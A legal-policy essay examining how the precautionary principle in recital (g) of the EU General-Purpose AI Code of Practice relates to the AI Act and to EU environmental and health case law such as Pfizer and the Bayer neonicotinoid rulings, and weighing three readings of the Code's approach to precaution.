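# Precaution and scarce evidence in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

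## The Code of Practice and its recital on precaution

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security Chapter opens with ten recitals (introductory clauses that state reasons and guide interpretation but impose no duties). Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to take protective measures before a risk is fully proven.

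The precautionary principle is well established in environmental and health law, where the uncertainty is usually about a substance or product. In the Code, it is about an AI model, and the company that built the model does most of the assessment. The company's obligations when data on a risk are scarce depend on the AI Act, the Code, and how the two fit together.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose AI cover models, the trained core on which others build products. Other provisions cover the finished products ("AI systems"). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) summarizes the definition of a general-purpose model as, roughly, one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks.

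Only providers of the most capable of these models have the heavier duties. Under Article 51, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this class, and put the floor for any general-purpose model at 10^23, a hundred times lower. The presumption is already a way of regulating on thin evidence, because a provider comes under the heavier duties on the basis of training computation, before anyone has shown that the model can do harm.

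Article 3(65), reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on the model. The definition covers harm that has not happened yet, because it includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it, by leaving systemic risk as a flexible legal category. If that is right, better data alone would not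 settle which risks count as systemic.

### A binding duty and a voluntary code

According to CSET's summary, Article 55(1) requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it for systemic risks, assess and mitigate any systemic risks it may pose, record and report serious incidents, and protect it against digital and physical intrusion. The duty to assess and mitigate is the broadest, and covers the sources of a risk as well as the model's development, placing on the market and use. The Act is vague about how a provider should do any of this.

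The Code fills that gap. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, facilitates the drafting of codes of practice that spell out the duties. Signing is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers may comply in some other way, but the duties in Article 55 bind them whether or not they sign.

Sources differ on the benefit of signing the Code. CSET, *Regulating AI Agents* and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) all describe it as a "presumption of conformity". The chapter itself is more guarded. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the expert working groups behind *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote into its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission's position, in its *General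 FAQ*, is in between. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore works as a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the text at least every two years.

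The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and had confirmed it as an official compliance tool by 1 August (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). The duties in the Act applied from 2 August 2025, but for the next year the Commission could not demand information, require access to models or order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those powers began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

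In early September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, as the company had announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. The list does not fully show who works under the Safety and Security Chapter, because providers with no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one can choose whether to sign it, and the list does not record their choice.

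That chapter is the one relevant to precaution, so "the Code" below means that chapter unless the context clearly refers to the whole document.

### From identification to report

A signatory preparing a new model first needs a Framework, a general document describing how it manages systemic risk and what risk it considers acceptable. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It then runs a full assessment at least once before release. It repeats the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and normally every six months for its most capable models. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute.

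The assessment begins with the signatory listing risks that could be systemic from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole), using literature, incident data and what it knows about similar models. It then works out which of these risks its own model poses. It must also always include four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* interprets this arrangement as a compromise. The negotiators had disagreed over whether the chapter should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to matters like fundamental rights, and the four mandatory risks are mostly extreme ones. For each identified risk, the signatory also writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

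The signatory then analyses the risk by gathering information that does not depend on the particular model, testing the model, working through how harm could unfold, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". The signatory continues monitoring after release and uses the results in the analysis.

Then the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers, mainly based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria where tiers do not suit. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, for example because its tests may not have shown the model's full ability. CSET notes that the provider itself chooses how much risk to accept, but considers it a safeguard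 that the provider chooses in advance and so cannot loosen the limit shortly before a release. That seems a little generous, because a signatory may revise its Framework if it records how and why in a changelog, a rule that documents changes more than it prevents them. *Global AI Governance Overview* argues that the chapter requires measurable tiers and thresholds without enough guidance on how to build a working system from them.

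If the risk is acceptable, the signatory may go ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add mitigations, and start again from risk identification. Safety mitigations, such as refusals, filters and staged access, change what the model does or who can use it, while security mitigations protect it from theft and unauthorised access.

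The last step is the Model Report, which the signatory gives to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must give a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit an interim version on time and the full report up to 15 business days late.

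### What recital (g) contains

In the first of Recital (g)'s two sentences, the signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", "particularly" for systemic risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment".

Read literally, the recital's sentence on precaution probably covers nearly every systemic risk that a provider will assess for some years to come. "Particularly" makes thin data the main case for the principle but does not limit the principle to that case. "Lack or quality" covers both risks with no recorded incidents and risks with many test results that deserve little trust. "Not yet" implies that the gap in the data is temporary. The standard is a "complete" assessment, which is hard to meet because evaluators often cannot tell whether a test drew out everything a model can do.

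The second sentence draws one consequence, that signatories should take into account "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories of models" when they identify systemic risks. For example, a model that writes very persuasive political messages but has only a few thousand users poses little threat to society as a whole at its present level of use. If its user base doubles every few months, extrapolation would lead the provider to identify the risk now, before there is any large effect to measure. This fits the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), where a model's reach is one of the things that make a risk systemic.

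The consequence stated in Recital (g) applies to identification, the first step of the process. The recital does not address how large a safety margin should be, when to hold a model back, or who must prove what. Even within identification, its effect varies by risk. The four specified risks go on the list automatically, without a forecast, so extrapolation can matter only to their scenarios, which the chapter treats as part of identification. Extrapolation matters more for the other risks, which a provider could otherwise leave out.

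The rest of the chapter also addresses uncertainty, notably in the safety margin and in a provision that lists forecasts of general trends as one way to gather information. But none of the ten Commitments uses the word "precautionary". Signatories "commit" in the Commitments and "will" act in the Measures beneath them, whereas in the recitals they "recognise". Whether this recognition changes a provider's duties depends on the effect EU law gives to recitals.

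Four other recitals bear on thin evidence:

- Recital (a), on managing risk over a model's whole lifecycle, will often hold signatories to state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule the risk out.
- Recital (c), on proportionality, ties the depth of scrutiny and the detail of reporting to the size of the risk.
- Recital (f), on innovation, concedes that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and leaves room for alternatives that do at least as well.
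- Recital (i), on interpretation, has every Commitment and Measure read in the light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks, with particular weight on purpose because AI develops so fast.

Recitals (a) and (c) are in some tension when data are scarce. Proportionality requires some idea of how large the risk is, which a provider lacks in the cases recital (g) describes. A provider that accepts a low first estimate could scale down the work that might have corrected it. Recital (a) works against this, because its wording keeps the stronger methods in place when there is doubt.

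### Does the AI Act name the principle?

The words "precautionary principle" do not appear in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), the classification rule and compute presumption for general-purpose AI models in Article 51(1) and (2), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b), or the examples of systemic risk in recital 110. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 regulation amending the Act, restates the Act's aims in its opening recital. It lists the internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection and support for innovation, but not precaution. The words may appear elsewhere in the Act, but these are the places where a reader would expect them.

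The Code's recitals also suggest that it takes the precautionary principle from EU law at large. Recital (a) cites recitals 114 and 115 of the Act, and recital (c) cites Article 56(2)(d), but recital (g) cites no provision of the Act. The Act does contain looser language that leaves room for precaution. Article 55(1)(b) covers "possible" systemic risks, and Article 3(65) covers effects that are "reasonably foreseeable". Both let a duty arise before harm occurs, and neither specifies how much evidence makes a risk possible or an effect foreseeable.

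## The precautionary principle in EU environmental and health law

Recital (g) names the precautionary principle without defining it, and the EU treaties do not define it either. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases EU environmental policy on the principle, along with preventive action, correcting damage at its source and making the polluter pay. The principle's content comes from a Commission policy paper, one article of food legislation, and a series of court cases about beef, animal feed, maize, petrol and insecticides.

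### From the environment to health

The Treaty prescribes the precautionary principle only for the environment, but the courts extended it to health. The fullest explanation is in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a judgment on antibiotics in animal feed by the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts (renamed the General Court in 2009). The Court reasoned that environmental policy under the Treaty aims, among other things, to protect human health, and that every other EU policy must take health into account. It concluded that the EU institutions could also rely on the principle in farm policy when acting to protect human health.

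*Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the European Commission intends to use the principle. It is guidance, not legislation, but it has some legal force against the Commission because the EU courts check whether institutions have followed their published guidelines on how they will use their discretion. In a later dispute over insecticides, the General Court assessed the Commission's decision against the Communication's passage on costs and benefits.

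The EU put the principle into legislation two years later, in Article 7 of the General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002). The article applies where, after an assessment of the available information, "the possibility of harmful effects on health is identified but scientific uncertainty persists". Authorities may then adopt provisional measures to ensure the level of health protection the EU has chosen, until they have the information for a fuller assessment. *The Impact of the Definition of the Precautionary Principle*, an article on EU food law, notes that this was the first legal definition of the principle for all EU food law and attributes much of the earlier controversy to the lack of one. The definition covers only food and feed. *Fact or Fiction*, an article on pesticide approvals, still refers to the principle's "definition (or lack thereof)" in EU law.

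The General Court's *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018) divides a precautionary decision into three stages. The authority identifies potentially harmful effects, assesses the associated risks, and takes protective measures if those risks exceed what is acceptable for society. Different rules apply at each stage, and the strictest rules govern the evidence an authority needs before it can act.

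### How much evidence is enough to act

In March 1996, a scientific committee advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and said that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE ("mad cow disease"). Nobody had proved that the disease could pass from cattle to people. A week later the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef. The National Farmers' Union challenged the ban, and in 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it (*National Farmers' Union*, C-157/96). The Court held that when the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, the institutions may act without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent".

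That formula has become standard. Paragraph 80 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) repeats it almost word for word for pesticides and the environment. The formula covers doubt about whether any harm occurs as well as about how bad a known harm is.

*Pfizer* set the minimum evidence required for a preventive measure. The institutions need not have conclusive evidence that a risk is real (paragraph 142), but cannot base a measure on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (paragraph 143). The data available at the time of the decision must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it, and lawyers call a risk without that support "hypothetical".

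The Court excluded hypothetical risks because zero risk does not exist. Nobody can prove that adding antibiotics to feed will never harm anyone, so if an authority could act merely because proof of safety was missing, it could ban any product. The Court thought acting on that basis was especially inappropriate for feed additives because EU law already required producers to get them authorised before sale, which is itself a form of precaution.

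A year later the Court of Justice applied the same limit to a national government. In August 2000, Italy had suspended the sale of foods made from several genetically modified maize lines, using a safeguard clause that let a member state temporarily restrict a food if it had detailed grounds for considering the food dangerous. Italy's own public health institute had found no risk to consumers on the existing evidence. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (C-236/01, 2003), the Court held that even a temporary measure needs a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow. The assessment must contain specific evidence that lets the government reasonably conclude, despite the remaining uncertainty, that the measure is necessary. The Court left it to the Italian court to apply this test. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the judgment, asks whether both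 sides had won. To some extent they had, since governments could still act on an incomplete assessment and the companies had confirmation that even a provisional ban needs specific evidence.

The Bayer litigation shows how little can separate a hypothetical risk from one that justifies precaution. In 2013, the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the danger to bees. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and pesticides, had assessed only their use on seeds and in granules, but the Commission also banned most spraying on leaves. Bayer argued that the risk from spraying was hypothetical. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the General Court had allowed the extension only as far as the Commission could "reasonably assume" that spraying posed similar risks to the uses EFSA had assessed (paragraphs 149 to 152).

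The General Court had examined two possible mechanisms. In the first, spray falls on the soil, the roots absorb the insecticide, and the plant carries it upwards. The court accepted this as a reasonable basis for the assumption. In the second, the insecticide moves down the plant, and the court found the studies on both sides too weak to support the Commission. An inference from a tested use to an untested one can therefore count as evidence if there is a plausible account of how the harm would occur.

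None of these judgments quantifies how much evidence is enough, and they probably could not. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) compared 15 laws and court decisions and found that the degree of uncertainty and the seriousness of hazard needed to invoke the principle were poorly defined. Lawmakers did not follow the Commission's guidance consistently. The courts did better, since they tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard.

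### How complete the assessment must be

A scientific assessment must come before a precautionary measure. In the usual steps described in *Pfizer*, experts identify the hazard, describe its effects, assess how much people are exposed to it, and combine the results to describe the risk. The aim is to estimate how probable and how serious the harmful effects would be (paragraph 148). On complex technical questions, the authority must leave this work to scientific experts, whose advice must meet standards of "excellence, independence and transparency" (paragraph 159).

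The precautionary principle applies when the science is incomplete. *Afton Chemical* (C-343/09, 2010) concerned MMT, a petrol additive containing manganese. A 2009 EU directive had limited manganese from MMT to 6 milligrams per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, and the manufacturer argued that the evidence of harm did not justify these limits. The Court of Justice upheld them. It held that, to apply the principle correctly, the legislature must identify the possible harm and comprehensively assess the risk, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the results are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm remains likely should the risk materialise, restrictive measures are justified.

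In 2021 the Court of Justice held in Bayer's case that an "exhaustive" assessment cannot be required where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle presupposes scientific uncertainty (paragraph 81). This is probably compatible with requiring a "comprehensive" assessment if the authority has to consider all the good evidence that exists but does not have to wait for more.

In March 2012, two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids could threaten bee colonies. In April, the Commission asked EFSA for an updated assessment by the end of the year. EFSA reported in January 2013 that several uses posed a high acute risk to honeybees, through drifting dust from treated seeds and residues in nectar and pollen. It also listed many gaps in the data. Bayer argued that the Commission had moved too fast and should have waited for a new guidance document on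 testing for risks to bees, which was not yet ready.

The General Court accepted that a later deadline would have produced a better assessment, and that the early one might mean failing to rule out some risks that did not exist. It still ruled for the Commission, because the Commission had to balance completeness against getting an answer in time, and the Court of Justice agreed. Studies already under way are no reason to postpone a measure (paragraph 82), and a company's right to be heard does not include time to run new studies to fill the gaps (paragraph 94). A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on the 2018 ruling described EFSA's roughly eight months as neither excessively short nor unusual, and the period was longer than the three months the pesticides regulation provides for.

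Much of the evidence also concerned individual bees, while the test in the pesticides regulation is whether a substance has unacceptable effects on the survival of bee colonies. Although everyone accepted that harm to individual bees and harm to colonies were correlated, nobody knew how many individual deaths would endanger a colony. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could conclude that a risk to colonies "could not be ruled out" (paragraph 139), and could act before that number was known.

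### Choosing a measure

Scientists assess the risk, but political institutions decide how much of it society should accept. Under *Pfizer*, they may consider how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it would last or could be reversed, whether it might appear late, and how concrete the risk looks on current knowledge. They must aim for a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest technically possible. They may also consider practical matters. The neonicotinoid rules banned use by amateur gardeners partly because nobody checks whether they follow the instructions, and in an EU-wide survey 34% of people said they read pesticide labels only sometimes or never. The Court of Justice treated the feasibility of controls as a legitimate factor in deciding what risk is acceptable (paragraphs 155 to 157).

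Once an authority decides to act, the Communication sets six conditions for the measure:

- **Proportionality.** The measure should fit the chosen level of protection. A total ban is not always the right response, but sometimes it is the only one available.
- **Non-discrimination.** Comparable situations should get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- **Consistency.** The measure should be similar in scope and nature to those already in place in equivalent areas where the data are complete.
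- **Costs and benefits.** The authority should compare acting with not acting, in the short and long term, and should not look only at money.
- **Review.** The measure should stay open to change as new scientific data arrive.
- **Responsibility for evidence.** The authority should be able to decide who must produce the evidence for a fuller assessment.

The proportionality test comes from general EU law. In paragraph 166 of its 2021 judgment, the Court of Justice, citing *Afton*, held that a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, that the authority must choose the least restrictive of several suitable options, and that the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. In food law, Article 7 adds that measures may restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, taking account of technical and economic feasibility.

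The courts have required only a limited assessment of the costs and benefits of precautionary measures. Before the Commission restricted neonicotinoids, its staff sent the responsible Commissioner a note with an annex. In the annex, staff summarised an industry-supplied study of the economic effects of a ban and acknowledged that the Commission had no complete overview of alternative products. Bayer complained that the Commission's whole impact assessment amounted to four bullet points, but the General Court found it sufficient. The court reasoned that precaution would be unnecessary if all the consequences of acting and not acting were known, so an authority need only have actually acquainted itself with the likely effects and taken them into account.

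On the same day in 2018, however, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by the chemical company BASF, because the Commission had made no impact assessment. Together, the two rulings suggest that the Commission must assess the impact of its restrictions, but that a limited assessment is enough.

Precautionary measures are provisional because they are subject to review, but they can stay in force for a long time. The EU presented its 1998 ban on certain antibiotics in feed as an interim measure, open to reconsideration after further investigation. It never lifted the ban, and from 2006 it prohibited all antibiotics as growth promoters. It also tightened its 2013 restrictions on neonicotinoids in 2018. Both reviews led to more protection, which may only mean that the early concerns were right. Still, neither the Communication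 nor Article 7 makes a measure lapse automatically if no new evidence arrives.

*The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the Communication, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under a precautionary measure, an authority may instead require the producer, manufacturer or importer to prove that there is no danger. The authority must decide this case by case and cannot extend the requirement to all products.

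### Virginiamycin: a ban against scientific advice

The *Pfizer* case shows how the stages work together and how far an authority may go when its own scientific advisers disagree with it. Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class that also includes medicines for people. Critics feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and related drugs, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in humans, and that doctors would lose a treatment.

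The evidence for this chain in 1998 was real but incomplete. As Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*, Denmark's veterinary laboratory warned in a report that virginiamycin in feed could produce resistance and that the resistance could pass to people. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but added that this could change and that continued use in feed would then increase the risk. Denmark banned virginiamycin on its own territory under a safeguard clause. Sweden was also pressing for a decision, since its EU accession terms let it keep its own rules on antibiotics in feed only until the end of 1998.

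The Commission consulted its expert body, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. SCAN thought a full risk assessment was impossible without figures for how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Within days, Denmark submitted a new study on live rats with further evidence of transfer, but SCAN replied only that the study added nothing new. In December, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. All four were also used to treat human infections.

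Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court but failed to get it suspended while the case was running. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on that ruling, *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999), stated that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. The full judgment came in September 2002.

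Much of the dispute was about SCAN, and the Court of First Instance separated its scientific advice from the institutions' political responsibility. SCAN's role was to analyse the facts so that the institutions could make an informed decision. It had no democratic mandate to decide what risk people should bear. The institutions could depart from its opinion only if they gave specific reasons with scientific backing at least equal to that of the opinion. The Court found that the Council had met this standard, in particular because it had relied mainly on points in SCAN's own analysis. On that account, SCAN and the Council disagreed less about the biology than about how much an authority must know before it acts. SCAN wanted the transfer of resistance measured, while the Council accepted good evidence that it could happen.

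The Court also rejected Pfizer's arguments that the consequences would be minor. Pfizer said that Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully. The Court answered that resistance was appearing worldwide, that the assessment had to cover the whole Community, and that resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". Pfizer said that new antibiotics could replace streptogramins, but the Court thought it valuable for doctors to have several antibiotics to choose from. Pfizer also argued that the resistant bacteria only infected people with weakened immune systems. The Court considered protecting the drugs that such patients depend on a legitimate aim.

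Irreversibility is the strongest part of this reasoning. The Council could restore the authorisation if later studies showed the fear to be unfounded, but the drug's effectiveness would be hard to restore if the fear was right. Had the Council waited for SCAN's figures, some of them would have come from the very harm the ban was meant to prevent. The Court upheld the ban because three scientific studies supported a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in people, and the institutions had made no manifest error in relying on them.

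The Court's treatment of procedure is less convincing. It held that the institutions may act on complex scientific material without a proper opinion from SCAN only in exceptional circumstances. It found that SCAN's brief reply on the rat study was not a proper opinion, and that the committee of member state representatives that had discussed the study was neither independent nor open enough to replace SCAN. But it treated the case as exceptional because the institutions already knew enough from the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments. In the parallel case, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the institutions had not consulted SCAN about the antibiotic in question, bacitracin zinc. The Court accepted SCAN's opinions on other antibiotics, together with general reports on resistance, as an adequate substitute. Segnana approves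 of the outcome, because deciding what risk is acceptable is a job for political bodies, but also notes the Court's "leniency". The Court excused the institutions in both of the cases where it announced the rule, so the rule may protect companies less than its wording suggests.

### Permission, duty and judicial review

Most statements of the principle permit action without requiring it. *National Farmers' Union* holds that institutions "may" take protective measures, and Article 7 uses the same word. EUbusiness' *General Food Law*, a guide to the legislation, calls the principle "an option open to risk managers". The Communication states that the right answer may sometimes be not to act, or at least not to pass a binding measure, and that an authority that does act can choose anything from legislation to a research project or a recommendation. In *Pfizer*, too, the authority has to decide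 whether to wait for better research or act on what it has.

Specific legislation can turn the option of taking precautionary measures into a duty. According to the 2021 *Bayer* judgment, it was "incumbent on the Commission" to take protective measures because a risk to bee colonies could not be ruled out (paragraph 139). But the pesticides regulation had already set approval criteria, and it requires the Commission to withdraw or amend an approval once it concludes that a substance no longer meets them. The duty came from the precautionary principle and the regulation together, so paragraph 139 does not mean that any authority must act whenever there is doubt.

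An authority can also break the principle by being too permissive. In 2007, the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat in a case brought by Sweden, partly because solid evidence raised reasonable doubts about its safety. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as an "inner limit" on the institutions' discretion. On this view, an institution misuses its discretion if it ignores serious doubts when it approves a product. However, the examples come from laws that make approval depend on safety, and it is much harder to win a case against an authority that has not regulated something.

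When an authority acts, the courts review its decision lightly. They ask whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and they do not replace its scientific judgment with their own. Its discretion covers the acceptable level of risk and, to some extent, the findings of fact. Companies therefore find it hard to win on the science, and the fipronil case shows that they do better when the authority has skipped a required step.

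After Bayer's defeat, Insurance Journal (2021) quoted a company spokesperson as saying the verdict seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, which need not even be new. This is roughly true of opening a review, which the Court of Justice held the Commission may do at any time and without new scientific knowledge (paragraph 50). But to restrict the product afterwards, the Commission must produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the approval criteria. Only then does the burden of proving that the criteria are met return to the manufacturer (paragraph 130).

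## Three readings of precaution in the Code

In the cases on antibiotics, maize and insecticides, a public authority took the precautionary measure and companies challenged it in court. Under the Code, the company itself makes the first decision. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is still precaution in the EU sense, and the text leaves room for three readings:

- **Precaution in practice.** The Code turns the EU principle into working duties. Signatories must look for risks before anyone has proved harm, add a margin for doubt, and not proceed unless the risk is acceptable.
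- **Provider-led risk management.** The principle appears in a recital, but the provider picks the evidence, the tiers and the margin.
- **Precaution without the science.** Signatories must guard against risks that may rest on forecasts and scenarios, where EU law would demand scientific data.

Such disputes are common around the AI Act. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a Cambridge commentary on the Act, said that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Much of the published argument is about the Act or the Code as a whole, so readers often have to infer an author's position on precaution.

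### Precaution in practice

A signatory goes through much the same stages as an authority taking a precautionary decision, and must act on incomplete knowledge at each one. The extrapolation in recital (g), the safety margin and the duty to hold back an unacceptable model all fit the EU's precautionary principle.

Some planning duties reach further ahead. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reprinted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a signatory must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that its existing models have reached. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also describe in advance which mitigations each tier would require. A signatory that does this properly has a response ready before the dangerous capability exists.

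The Code is stricter than the general precautionary principle in one respect. EU institutions can usually choose not to act under uncertainty, but a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must act.

Soder and Prović (2025) give this reading some support in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, although they write about enforcement, not precaution. They note that companies must explicitly decide whether to go ahead based on pre-set thresholds, and stress the legal force behind this process. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases the AI Office can call for a model to be withdrawn from the market. The voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul have no comparable enforcement.

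Legal scholars have described the Act itself in precautionary terms. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act's risk categories as an attempt to reconcile the precautionary principle with proportionality. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports that Keller and colleagues, and Kutterer, see the label "systemic risk" for general-purpose models as "more about precaution under uncertainty" than about identified threats to a system's stability. Since the Code spells out the Act's duties, it could plausibly share this precautionary aim, but it could still fail to achieve it.

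The most ambitious argument comes from international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They concede that nobody knows the probability, but think the harm would be so large and irreversible that scientific uncertainty cannot excuse inaction. They wrote before the final Code appeared and complained that the Act did not directly confront the risk of extinction. The Code partly addresses this complaint by requiring every signatory to assess loss of control. However, their argument is about the duties of states, and gives little guidance on how a company should weigh a doubtful test result.

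The experts who led the drafting would be the natural defenders of this reading, but they do not mention precaution in their statement on the day of publication, which the Future of Life Institute reprints with the text. They call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They presumably thought that the principle mattered, since they put it in a recital, but they did not use it to defend the chapter. The text of the Code allows the "precaution in practice" reading, and scholarship on the Act supports it.

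### Provider-led risk management

Critics who hold this reading accept that signatories must do a great deal, but object that signatories control the decisions that determine the outcome.

ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* states this reading most directly. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, concludes that the Code reflects "a weakened interpretation of the Precautionary Principle". Its president, Catelijne Muller, presented its views in the working groups that discussed the drafts. ALLAI offers several arguments, some stronger than others.

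One reading of precaution is that no systemic risk is acceptable, so the Code should not have tiers of acceptable risk. EU law gives this reading little support, because the courts expect authorities to accept some risk, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, not eliminate them.

ALLAI has a much stronger argument when it objects to who sets the limit. Systemic risks threaten public safety and democracy, which governments and courts exist to protect, and ALLAI thinks commercial actors should not decide how much of that risk is acceptable. *Pfizer* supports this objection, since a company that profits from the release has an even weaker claim to decide this than the scientific committee whose mandate the Court found lacking. ALLAI also wants any provider that releases a model despite a systemic risk to show what public benefit the model brings. This requirement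 resembles the cost-benefit condition in the Commission's Communication.

ALLAI's complaint about reporting is partly mistaken. It claims that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment, although the same document describes the duty to submit a Model Report before a model goes on the market. Two related worries remain. A signatory can avoid independent external evaluation by showing that its model is similarly safe to one already on the market, or that it could not find a suitable evaluator. Models that companies use only internally can still leak, or insiders can misuse them.

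ALLAI's account of the drafting is also mixed evidence. According to ALLAI, earlier drafts required a provider to intervene only if it projected that a model would reach an "unacceptable risk" threshold and no effective mitigation existed. ALLAI argued that this undermined the precautionary principle in the recitals, and the drafters removed the condition. So even the account of one of the Code's sharpest critics implies that the final text is more precautionary than the earlier drafts. But ALLAI also objects that the last stages of drafting included several closed-door workshops with providers, and that the final text largely formalises policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

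Soder and Prović agree that the Code resembles companies' existing practices but view the resemblance more favorably. In their view, the Code adds detail and legal weight to those practices. A rule's origin doesn't settle whether it is precautionary, because a company can adopt a cautious policy on its own initiative. The origin does matter, however, if the companies' policies were lax to begin with or if the Code lets them loosen those policies later.

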